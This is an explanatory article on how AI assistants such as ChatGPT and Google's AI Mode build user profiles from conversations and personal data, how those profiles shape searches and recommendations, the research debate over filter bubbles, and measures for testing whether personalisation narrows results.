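# How user profiles extracted by AI assistants can narrow search results and recommendations, and how to measure it

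## How an assistant turns conversations into a profile and uses it to search

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Google says AI Mode passed one billion monthly users within a year of its launch (PPC Land, 2026). Many assistants, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI, now personalise their answers by storing information about each user and applying it in later conversations, so two people who ask the same question can get different replies.

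When an assistant remembers a user's diet, job or home town, the user does not have to explain it again, and the assistant can skip suggestions that would be useless to them. It can also leave out suggestions the user would have welcomed, or act on wrong information. Both effects depend on how the assistant uses a remark from one conversation to shape a search in another.

An assistant writes its replies with a language model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces its answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text so far. The text that the model works from at any moment is its context, which includes the user's question, the earlier part of the conversation, instructions from the company and anything else the system adds. A conversation does not normally change the model itself, so a remark from last month can influence today's answer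 only if the system has stored it and puts it back into the context.

Memory here means everything an assistant stores about a user between conversations. The user profile is a summary within that memory, a short text or set of fields describing the user that a language model writes from the user's conversations or other data. Memory may also include past conversations. Retrieval means fetching material from outside the model, either from the web or from the user's own stored data, and adding it to the context. Before a web search, the assistant usually turns the user's message into one or more search queries, which is called query rewriting. In profile-driven retrieval, the profile helps decide what the system fetches.

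### From a remark to a restaurant

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco. When that user later asks for nearby restaurants they might like, ChatGPT may add both details and search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco".

OpenAI only outlines the steps in between, but *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf, 2025) gives more detail about a research system with the same kinds of parts. The assistant they built keeps a written profile separate from its store of past conversations.

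The assistant first extracts information about the user from the conversation. In the system that Westhäußer and colleagues built, the profile starts as a structured record with empty categories such as name, age, preferences, interests, personality traits and tone of conversation. A language model goes through the current conversation and fills in whatever it can. If a user asking for a recipe mentions being vegan and living in San Francisco, "vegan" would go under preferences and "San Francisco" among the basic facts. Separately, after every exchange, a model condenses the conversation into a short note and stores it in long-term memory.

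New conversations then change what the system has stored. Rewriting stored memories into shorter or more general text is called consolidation. OpenAI's version, called dreaming, runs in the background. In an example from OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the stored text "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip, and restaurant suggestions go back to the user's home area. For the vegan user, the same process should replace San Francisco with the new city if a later conversation mentions a move.

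An assistant can use stored information to answer a new question in two ways. It can put the user's profile in the model's context every time, or it can search past conversations and add only the parts that seem relevant. If the profile is always included, the model sees the user's diet when answering a question about restaurants, but also when answering one about tax law, where it is irrelevant. Searching avoids some of this, but it can miss relevant remarks or retrieve irrelevant ones.

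The usual method for looking things up is similarity search. The system converts each stored note into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with related meanings close together, and it converts the new question in the same way. It then compares the question *q* with each note *m*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the restaurant question is (0.8, 0.6), the note "is vegan" is (0.6, 0.8), and a note about a bookshelf the user is building is (0.6, −0.8). The vegan note scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the bookshelf note scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the system adds the first to the context and leaves out the second. Westhäußer and colleagues also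 link each note to the five most closely related ones, and fetch those too when they retrieve the note.

The assistant then rewrites the request as a search query, which it does with or without memory. In another of OpenAI's examples, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after processing the results, for something more specific. Location can come from the user's internet address, so a person in the San Francisco area who asks for good restaurants "near me" may trigger the query "top restaurants San Francisco". In the vegan user's query, the city could have come from either the internet address or memory, but the word "vegan" could only have come from memory.

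ChatGPT sometimes sends these queries to outside search providers. OpenAI states that it does not give them the user's IP address or account information, though it may share a general location. The providers don't receive the profile, so it can affect their results only through the wording of the query and the choice of location. A researcher who can see the queries can therefore see most of how the profile affected the search at this stage.

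ChatGPT then ranks the results. OpenAI says the ranking uses "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" but doesn't list them. The model chooses which sources to draw on and writes an answer with links to some of them. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

The model can use the profile again when it writes the answer, even if the query contained no personal detail. In the research system, the component that writes the reply uses the profile to adapt it to the user. In one demonstration from OpenAI's June announcement, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the waterfront, Chinatown, Little India, food at the city's hawker centres, and a last day at either the Botanic Gardens or the beaches of Sentosa. With memory of the user's interest in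 wildlife photography and dislike of cramped solo seating, it gives a full day to the wildlife parks at Mandai, advises skipping Sentosa unless the user specifically wants a beach, and ranks hawker centres last. The second plan is probably better for that person, but the profile has pushed several of Singapore's best-known attractions down or off the list. OpenAI picked the example to show the feature at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often personalization works this well.

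### What ChatGPT stores and what it shows the user

ChatGPT's memory has had two designs, and users may still encounter both. OpenAI introduced the first, saved memories, in April 2024. These are a list of separate items that ChatGPT wrote only during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as a user's instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of the background process, which draws on past chats without being asked. The June 2026 version based the whole system on that process, starting with paying users in the United States, with other countries and free users to follow.

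OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, describes the newer design, "improved memory", as a continually updated summary of relevant context. Users can return to the older list where that option is available. The information can come from past chats, saved memories, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (directions the user writes for ChatGPT). OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not search the user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer. It does not specify whether the summary itself enters the context every time.

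Users can read the summary, correct it and delete items from it, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. A personalised answer may also come with a Sources list showing the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. OpenAI cautions that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". If the vegan user's restaurant list comes with a link to an old chat about recipes, the user knows that the chat contributed but cannot rule out other influences.

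Deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wants ChatGPT to stop treating them as vegan may have to remove that detail from the summary, the saved memories, the original chat and any file or connected app that mentions it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Users can also start a temporary chat without personalisation, which can serve as a control in experiments.

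In its June announcement, OpenAI says that when it develops memory, it tests whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and keeps up with the passage of time. It reports improvement on all three. These are sensible goals, but none concerns the range of suggestions. When a vegetarian asks for meal ideas, the test is whether the suggestions are vegetarian, so an answer would pass whether it offered two vegetarian dishes or ten.

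### Google's Personal Intelligence

Google builds its user profiles from a wider set of material. Its Personal Intelligence feature lets AI Mode draw on a person's data in other Google services. Google opened the feature in January 2026 to paying subscribers in the United States, who could connect Gmail and Google Photos (Google, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, 2026). Free users in the United States got it in March, on personal accounts but not business or school accounts (Google, *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). In May Google extended it to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required (Google, *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026).

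Google has also expanded the data that AI Mode can use, adding Calendar in July (Southern, 2026, *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*). On 23 November, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced connections to Google Wallet, Drive and the separate Gemini assistant. Wallet came first, with the other two due in the following weeks. AI Mode can read spending information from Wallet but cannot move money.

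These connections are off by default. Users have to choose each app, and they can disconnect it later. Google encourages users to switch the feature on with pop-up notices in AI Mode, as Schwartz (2026) described in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*. According to Google's help page, the permission users give when they connect an app extends beyond AI Mode to all its Search services, including Maps, Shopping, News, Flights and Hotels.

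People who have never connected Gmail may still get personalised answers based on their recent searches. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reported that AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary Google results, would begin tailoring responses to users' recent searches. Users can turn this off in their settings, but the report mentions no step for turning it on. Schenck's *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (2026) likewise described it as a general change to both products. Six days earlier, Google's *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026) had announced a way to hold a conversation without personalisation.

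Google uses lookup for at least part of this. Gizbot reported that Google uses a method called context packing, which sends the model only the relevant emails or photos, and only when an answer needs them. Google gives the example of a restaurant request, which might bring in past reservations.

When the system uses emails and photos, it has to guess more about what people want. A stated preference is one the user has put into words, such as "I'm vegan", while an inferred preference is one the system has worked out from something else. In Google's launch example, AI Mode recommends an old-fashioned ice cream parlour for a family trip because the user's photo library contains many ice-cream selfies. The photos are good evidence that somebody ate ice cream on earlier holidays, but the system is guessing that the family wants to plan the next one around it.

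The restaurant example contains both explicit and implicit preferences. Veganism is a constraint the user states. The user also states that they live in San Francisco, but the system infers that they want local results, which is why OpenAI lists "I live near San Francisco" under implicit preferences. That inference is nearly always right for restaurants, but it could misdirect a search for the city with the best vegan food. Westhäußer and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. They describe personalisation in their system as both explicit, because the user supplies the content, and implicit, because the system decides what to keep.

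Inferred preferences are harder for a user to correct, since the user may never have stated them. Google acknowledged at launch that its systems "might incorrectly make connections between unrelated topics", and it suggests that users reply with a correction. It has also promised an icon under tailored answers that will show the context AI Mode used. A user who sees an outdated diet there could answer "I'm no longer a vegetarian". This will help with mistakes that people notice, but few users will notice that a restaurant is missing from their results.

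### How this differs from older web search

Web search was somewhat personalized long before assistants had memory. A search engine found pages that matched the words a user typed and ranked them, adjusting the ranking mostly by the user's location and past clicks. Someone in San Francisco who searched for "restaurants" got places in San Francisco, and someone who often clicked on one newspaper might find it nearer the top. Search companies kept long histories of what people did, but used them mostly to change the order of the results.

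The assistant also uses the profile to change the search query. Users of older search engines wrote their own queries and could see and edit them, but an assistant turns the user's message into queries that the user may never look at. If the results seem thin, it is not obvious that a word the assistant added from the profile, such as "vegan", is responsible.

Changing the query also has a stronger effect than changing the order of the results. When a search engine moves a page from third place to eighth, a patient user can still find it, but adding a word to the query changes which pages it returns. An Ethiopian restaurant in San Francisco might serve a dozen vegan dishes without advertising itself as vegan. It could easily appear in the results for "top restaurants San Francisco" and be missing from those for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco", and ranking cannot promote a page that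 the search did not return. The reason to add the word is that it brings up small vegan cafés that the general query would have buried.

The answer narrows the selection further, because an assistant typically names and explains a handful of places, while older search engines returned pages of links. ChatGPT can send more queries after the first results come back, so it could still find the Ethiopian restaurant. OpenAI does not state whether any of those later queries leave out the personal detail that shaped the first one.

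## What counts as narrowing, and when it is harmful

A vegan in San Francisco loses nothing when a list of recommended restaurants leaves out steakhouses, but does lose something when it leaves out an Ethiopian restaurant with a dozen vegan dishes. Both omissions shorten the list, so counting the results cannot distinguish them.

A user profile narrows results when it reduces the range of useful options, sources or viewpoints that a system shows the user. Let *U* be the options that would be useful to the user, *A*₀ the options the assistant shows without the profile, and *A*₁ the options it shows with it. The profile has narrowed the results if *A*₁ ∩ *U* covers fewer kinds of option than *A*₀ ∩ *U*. An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so *A*₀ and *A*₁ should each pool the answers from several attempts.

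An option is useful if it would serve this user, for this request, now. Range is the number of different kinds of option, so it can grow while the list shrinks. Suppose a vegan user asks for restaurants. Without the profile, the assistant names eight, of which three (one Ethiopian, one Indian, one Mexican) serve proper vegan meals. With the profile, it names five, all of them vegan. The useful range grows from three kinds to five if each restaurant serves a different cuisine, but falls to one if all five are burger cafés.

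How much a profile appears to narrow results depends on how finely a researcher categorizes the options. Sukiennik, Gao and Li found in 2024 that filter bubbles look stronger as items are classified in more detail, as *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) notes. A claim that a profile narrows results therefore means little unless the researcher defines the categories.

Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or posts, often compare a user's results over time. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) gives Michiels and colleagues' definition of a technological filter bubble as a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations that results from the choices of those involved in recommending. But recommendations can also become less diverse because a person's tastes have settled. Comparing the same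 system's results with and without the profile on the same day isolates the profile's effect.

### Relevance, echo chambers and over-personalisation

Much of what a good profile removes is irrelevant to the user. A steakhouse is outside *U* for the vegan, so dropping it doesn't reduce the useful range. How much range a person wants also depends on the request. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) contrasts someone looking up a local football score, who wants a short list, with someone who has no idea what present to buy for children and wants a broad choice. A profile can do little harm to the football search because the useful set has one member.

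An echo chamber comes from people's own choices and contacts. Fletcher, in *The truth behind filter bubbles*, describes it as what might happen when we see too much news that we like or agree with. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) describes it as forming in groups, when a community repeats a shared view and plays down others. A filter bubble comes from a system's selection and can affect a single person. Assistants make the two harder to tell apart because they write the profile from the user's own remarks. But a user who asks for vegan recipes has chosen them, while an assistant that adds "vegan" to a search the user phrased without it has made that choice for the user.

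Over-personalisation is the use of personal information where the question does not call for it. An assistant that mentions the user's diet while explaining a tax deadline has over-personalised the answer without leaving anything out. Relevant information can also narrow results. Diet is relevant to a restaurant search, yet the word "vegan" in the query can still remove the Ethiopian restaurant. To help decide what a question calls for, *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) sorts stored preferences into those the assistant should ignore, those it should take into account alongside general suggestions, and those that must determine the answer. For someone ordering food, vegetarianism must determine the answer, while a liking for spicy dishes should only add some spicy options.

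### One user's range and the differences between users

Homogenisation means that different users see the same things. It sounds like another word for narrowing, but one person's range and the differences between people are separate quantities. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, give each item a position on a scale and measure both. Intra-user diversity is the variance of the positions of the items one user consumes, averaged over all users. Inter-user diversity is the variance of the users' average positions. They then define

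filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

Take two invented newspaper readers, Ana and Ben, and a scale from 0 for purely local stories to 10 for purely international ones.

| Situation | Ana reads | Ben reads | Range within a user | Difference between users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Popular stories for everyone | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
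| A mixture for each reader | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.15 |

The mixture widens the range of what each of them reads and reduces the difference between them. A system that learned their habits and gave Ana local stories and Ben international ones would reverse both effects. If everyone were given popular stories, the ratio would drop to zero although neither would read any more widely than before. Anwar and colleagues found something close to this when they simulated 1,000 users choosing one item a round for 100 rounds. Recommendations based on past consumption drew everybody towards the most popular kinds of item and barely changed the range of any individual.

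Without profiles, two people who ask an assistant the same question will probably get similar answers. Profiles make their answers diverge. A researcher who pooled the answers given to a thousand users might therefore find more variety with profiles switched on, even if each user saw less. This is why the definition of narrowing is based on what each user sees.

### Four hard cases

Adding "vegan" to the restaurant search can widen or narrow the useful range. The user may lose the Ethiopian restaurant, but the useful range still grows if the vegan cafés that replace it are varied enough. If the user is booking a table for six friends who eat meat, however, *U* contains places that suit the whole party, and a list of strictly vegan cafés misses most of them.

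In an example from Feng and colleagues, a parent who likes to eat plenty of protein asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has recently taken to vegetables. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, suggested chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu and vegetable stew, a vegetable omelette, beef and vegetable salad, and a stir-fry of edamame, carrot and shrimp. Every dish adds a protein-rich food to the vegetables. Feng and colleagues class this as a filter-bubble error, because the preference belongs to the parent and the request is about the child. It is over-personalisation, and very likely narrowing too, since an assistant that didn't know the parent's preference would presumably have offered some dishes made mainly of vegetables. However, Feng and colleagues compared the answer with what they judged the parent to want, and showing that the profile narrowed the suggestions would also require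 the model's answer without the profile. The harm is small here, because most of these dishes are good dinners.

News is harder, because people disagree about what is useful. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who once expressed frustration with immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that has stored the complaint may keep suggesting negative stories about people from abroad and pass over other local issues. The user asked for local news, so a story about a nearby school closing belongs in *U*, because the closure may affect them whether or not they would click on the story. If "useful" meant "likely to be clicked", the results might not count as narrowed, since the user might click on every negative story. Including the school closure is a judgement about the request, and others could judge this differently. Tan and colleagues accept that whether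 a stored preference applies to a given question may be open to debate.

Finally, suppose the vegan user began eating fish last spring, but the profile still contains "vegan". The assistant's list of vegan cafés fits the profile, but it omits seafood restaurants that are now relevant to the user, so the results have narrowed. A tester who treats the profile as the truth about the user will never detect this, which is why *U* has to come from the user's present needs.

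### The argument that profile-driven search harms users

The case against profile-driven search rests on four premises:

1. The profile reduces the range of options the assistant shows.
2. Some of the options it leaves out would have been useful.
3. The user does not know that they are missing.
4. The user would not have found them otherwise.

A user profile may not reduce the range of results at all. An assistant that names five restaurants may name five with or without the profile, and the profile may only change which ones. The unpersonalised answer is not a neutral sample either. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that language models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one. A couple planning a wedding in Lagos could therefore get a wider useful selection once the assistant knows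 where they live. Claims of narrowing need evidence in each case, and there is some: Tan and colleagues found less variety in answers to open-ended questions with every memory system they tested.

A profile that removes options does little harm when good alternatives remain. A person has time to consider only a few restaurants, and losing the sixth-best hardly matters if the other five are good. This defence of personalisation is much less convincing when the missing option has no substitute, as with the school closure, or when the assistant has inferred the preference from thin evidence, for example by concluding from one complaint about immigration that somebody wants no other news.

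The claim that users don't notice narrowing goes back to *Cause for Concern*, an extract from *The Filter Bubble*, the 2011 book by the American activist Eli Pariser that gave the phenomenon its name. Pariser argues that someone who turns on Fox News or reads *The Nation* has chosen a filter and can guess which way the editors lean, whereas users of personalised sites have not chosen the criteria and can easily take the results for an unbiased picture. Recent findings on chatbots lend this some support. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from eighty people, in which the system had created 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. It also mentions interviews with twenty people, all of whom preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly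 because they thought AI was less biased.

Narrowing is easier to notice when it follows from a preference the user stated. A vegan who gets vegan restaurants will probably know why, and ChatGPT users can check the memory summary and the Sources list or switch personalisation off. But the summary and the list don't show which results the assistant left out because of the profile. To find that out, the user would have to ask again without the profile and compare the results.

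An omission the user doesn't notice does no harm if they come across the option anyway. They may walk past the restaurant, hear about it from a friend or read about it on another website. People also limit their own choices, and might have considered even fewer options without the assistant. This objection is weaker the more of their searching a person does through the assistant, so it applies less to someone who gets all their news from ChatGPT than to someone who occasionally asks it about dinner.

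Even if all four premises hold, the user may be better off on balance, because the profile also has benefits. Gârbacea makes the fullest case for them. Companies usually train a model on the combined preferences of many raters. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, the model learns to be direct and suits the other 40 per cent badly. People whose tastes are unusual in several ways at once are served worst. She argues that personalisation serves them much better without serving the majority worse, saves everyone from repeating instructions, and lets people act on their own values instead of the dominant group's. Personalisation matters most in fields such as health care, where an explanation has to fit the patient's reading level and culture.

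She also cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language tasks. Those tests reward a model for matching what a particular user wrote or chose before. The gains are good evidence that personalised models fit users better, but they don't show whether the models offer a narrower range of options, because the tests don't penalise a model for options it never mentions. Gârbacea counts filter bubbles among the real risks and thinks developers can manage them by limiting how far a model adapts.

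The case for using a profile is strongest when the user has unusual needs. Most of a general list of restaurants is useless to a wheelchair user with coeliac disease, and an assistant that remembers both facts can offer a wider choice of places that work. The four premises apply most strongly at the other extreme, when the question is an open one about news or ideas, the assistant guessed the preference, and the user looks nowhere else.

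### The dispute over filter bubbles

Concerns about narrowing predate AI assistants. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already described "information cocoons", in which people isolate themselves through the topics they choose online. Pariser shifted attention from users' choices to the websites. Around the time of his book, the introduction to Democracy Now!'s *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble* gave the example of a 2011 search for "Egypt", which might bring one person news of the revolution and another only holiday offers. The example shows a difference between users, but not whether either saw a narrower page than an unpersonalised search would have produced. Much of the later dispute comes from confusing difference with narrowing.

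Tien Nguyen and colleagues ran an early test of this idea on MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on users' ratings. They excluded each person's first 15 ratings and the following three months, then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten (Nguyen 2014). Using descriptive tags to judge how similar the films were, they compared people who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with people who had taken none. Both the recommendations and the films people watched narrowed over time, but the films watched by people who took recommendations narrowed less. In the published paper, Nguyen, Hui and their co-authors call the narrowing of recommendations slight and add that people who took them rated films more highly.

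Both sides now cite this study. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) uses it to support the statement that Pariser's thesis "has held up well empirically", which fits the fall over time. Sceptics cite the comparison between the two groups, which is closer to the definition of narrowing used here. The comparison is also imperfect, because people chose whether to follow the recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, 2020) reproduced the pattern in a simulation. Simulated users chose increasingly similar items even without recommendations, while recommendations widened each user's range and made users more like one another.

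Studies of news and politics have been just as mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues, which found that filtering in Facebook's news feed cut exposure to opposing views by 15 per cent, and a 2016 study by Flaxman and colleagues, which found that recommendation algorithms led people to more varied news than they would have found alone. *Google News and machine gatekeepers* reports that studies of search engines had also conflicted, with Hannak and colleagues finding evidence of personalisation in 2013.

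Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, tested how explicit personalisation, which a user sets, and implicit personalisation, which Google infers from behaviour, affect the diversity of content and sources in Google News. Apart from small effects of implicit personalisation on content, they found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. However, Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many people read. This bias was general, so it is a form of homogenisation and would limit a user's choice of sources even if Google knew nothing about them.

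Most reviewers have sided with the sceptics. *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) separates personalisation that people choose from personalisation that algorithms apply without being asked, and finds little evidence to justify worry about either. *Filter bubble* (Bruns, 2019) concludes that people who use search engines and social media seem, if anything, to have a more diverse news diet than people who don't. The philosopher David Coady would drop the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" because he thinks they add nothing to plainer words and tend to narrow public debate themselves.

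*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the newest large review, examined 129 studies and traced much of the disagreement about echo chambers to differences in concepts and methods. It reports that researchers who map networks of like-minded people tend to find echo chambers, while those who run surveys or measure everything a person is exposed to tend not to. Both sets of findings can be correct, since a person can belong to a close political group online and still see varied news elsewhere.

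### Why the older findings may not carry over to assistants

The reassuring results come from systems that chose and ordered items for people to browse. An assistant also writes the query and the answer. Haim and colleagues could check the stories Google News listed, but someone reading an assistant's summary has no comparable list to show what was left out.

Feng and colleagues note that older recommenders learn from large logs of clicks and rank a fixed set of items, while assistants work from a small amount of text about the user and can write anything. One remark in a twenty-line profile can carry more weight than one click among thousands. MovieLens also drew its suggestions from other people's ratings, which a written profile does not include. Those ratings probably help explain why MovieLens led users to films they would not have picked themselves.

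People's habits may also be changing. The finding that search and social media users get varied news depends on their visiting many sites, and an assistant that answers a question in full gives them less reason to do so. In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues warned that if personalised news became people's main source of information, "problems for our democracy could indeed arise".

None of this proves that assistants are worse. They can run several searches for one question, and users can ask for something different. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulation that recommenders that generate suggestions the way language models generate text generally preserved a broader selection for each user than older designs did. In April 2026, CJR reported that no study had tested how personalisation features affect the news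 and news sources that chatbots present.

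## Measures of how narrow a set of results is

To show that a profile has narrowed someone's results, a researcher has to measure the range of results with and without the profile. The right measure depends on whether the assistant gives a list, such as restaurants, a single recommendation that changes between attempts, or a set of cited websites, and every measure misses some aspect of the range.

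### Options in one answer

Start with an answer that lists options, such as restaurants or ways to earn extra money. Let *V* be all the options the assistant might have listed and *A* the ones in the answer. As before, *U* is the set useful to this user, *A*₀ the answer without the profile and *A*₁ the answer with it. Vertical bars give the number of items in a set. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, define three measures for a test called PRISK:

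coverage rate = |*A*| / |*V*|

useful-item recall = |*A* ∩ *U*| / |*U*|

relative coverage = |*A*₁| / |*A*₀|

A fourth measure, the useful share, is the one search engineers call precision:

useful share = |*A* ∩ *U*| / |*A*|

Suppose there are twenty options and eight of them suit the user. The generic answer lists ten options, six of them suitable. The answer that uses the profile lists five, all suitable.

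| | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | 10 | 5 |
| Suitable options listed | 6 | 5 |
| Coverage rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| Useful-item recall | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Useful share | 6/10 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

A developer who tracks only the useful share sees it rise from 0.6 to 1.0 and concludes that the profile improved the answer, even though the user sees one fewer suitable option. The formula doesn't include the number of suitable options that exist, so an answer that named a single suitable restaurant would also get 1.0. OpenAI's check that a vegetarian's meal suggestions are vegetarian also leaves out this number.

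Coverage has the opposite fault, because it falls even when the lost options were no use to the user. It halves here, but four of the five lost options were of that kind, and a profile that removes steakhouses from a vegan's list should lower it. Relative coverage (5/10 = 0.5) has the same fault, but it is easier to calculate because it doesn't require a list of everything that exists.

Useful-item recall comes closest to the definition of narrowing, since only the loss of a useful option can reduce it, but it favours long answers. If the ten generic options came in random order, the first five would include three suitable ones on average, a recall of 0.375, compared with 0.625 for the five options chosen using the profile. The profile therefore improved the selection, and recall fell only because the answer was shorter. A tester can separate the effect of the profile from the effect of length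 by asking for the same number of options with and without it. Many people would prefer the shorter answer anyway, because the longer one adds only one suitable option along with four unsuitable ones. The shorter answer is a good choice for dinner, but perhaps not for choosing a medical treatment.

Recall also counts similar options separately, so five vegan burger cafés would score as well as five vegan restaurants with different cuisines. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues merge similar items before counting, so "Freelance Photography" and "Real Estate Photography" both become "Photography".

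Relative coverage is also sensitive to chance differences in the generic answer. For one PRISK question, the generic answers for five invented users have five, six, seven, eight and nine options, presumably because Wang and colleagues generated a new one for each user. With the profile, the first user got six options and the fifth got five, but their relative coverage was 1.2 and 0.56. The first figure looks like widening and the second like severe narrowing, mostly because the two generic answers had five and nine options.

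### The same question asked many times

When a question calls for one recommendation, a single answer can't show how narrow the results are. A tester can ask the question *k* times in separate conversations and see how often the recommendation changes. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) groups functionally equivalent answers together. Two answers belong to different groups only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names belong to the same group. Distinct-k is the number of groups among the *k* answers.

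Distinct-k ignores how evenly the answers fall into the groups. Tan and colleagues add class entropy, which takes the share *s* of the answers in each group:

*H* = −Σ *s* log₂ *s*

The result is in bits. It is 0 when all the answers are of one kind. With ten answers, the maximum is 3.32, when all ten are of different kinds.

Suppose a tester asks ten times for one good restaurant. Without the profile, the answers fall into groups of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The group of three contributes 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52 bits, each group of two contributes 0.46 and each single answer 0.33, so the entropy is 2.45 bits. With the profile, the groups are 8, 1 and 1, and the entropy is 0.26 + 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.92 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would be just as varied, which is about 5.5 without the profile and 1.9 with it.

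In the same example, distinct-k falls from 6 to 3. It would also be 3 if the profiled answers had split 4, 3 and 3, but their entropy would then be 1.57 bits. Tan and colleagues compared sets of 5, 10 and 20 answers and found that both entropy and distinct-k rise as the tester collects more answers, so figures from tests with different values of *k* are not comparable.

However, a user usually sees only one answer. Someone who asks once and gets a good restaurant loses nothing, even if the assistant names that restaurant eight times in ten. Low entropy matters when the same person asks repeatedly or when many people ask. The chance that two separate attempts give the same kind of answer is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.20 without the profile and 0.66 with it. If a thousand people with the same profile asked the question, the assistant would send roughly 800 of them to one restaurant,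 compared with about 300 to the most popular restaurant if it didn't use the profile.

Zhang and colleagues build the user's limited attention into another measure. They suppose that after each answer the user asks for another with probability *r*, which they call patience:

utility = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r*^*k*) × Σ *r*^(*i*−1) *u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i*, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the sum includes only answers of a kind the user has not seen yet. They set *r* at 0.8, which gives the tenth answer about 13 per cent of the weight of the first. At *r* = 0 only the first answer counts, so variety adds nothing to the score. The right value surely differs between someone choosing a holiday and someone looking for a phone number.

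These tests start every attempt from the same stored history. A real assistant might remember last Friday's restaurant and avoid it, or mistake it for a favourite and suggest it again. Distinct-k and class entropy can capture these effects only if the tester lets the memory change between questions.

### Cited sources

The simplest measure of source variety is the number of websites an answer cites. It can give a different result from measures of how evenly citations are spread. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited 3.4 domains per response on average, while Google and Bing returned 7.3. But the AI engines spread their citations more evenly over the web as a whole, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every site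 gets an equal share and approaches 1 when a few sites get nearly all the citations. A person asking one question therefore sees fewer sources, even though the engine cites a broad range over thousands of questions.

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Applied to citations, with *s* as each site's share, it is

HHI = Σ *s*²

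and 1/HHI gives the effective number of equally sized sources. Ten citations split 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 have an index of 0.20, equivalent to five equal sources. A split of 8, 1 and 1 gives 0.66, or about 1.5 sources. This is the same sum as the chance of getting the same kind of answer twice.

The index and a plain count can rank markets differently. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) applies the index to news companies' percentage shares of web traffic, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Türkiye has 26 owners and scores 1,360. Britain has 215 identified owners but is more concentrated, at 1,877, because the BBC alone has 40 per cent of the traffic. A high score does not show that people are badly informed, since a dominant public broadcaster raises it as much as a rumour site with the same share would.

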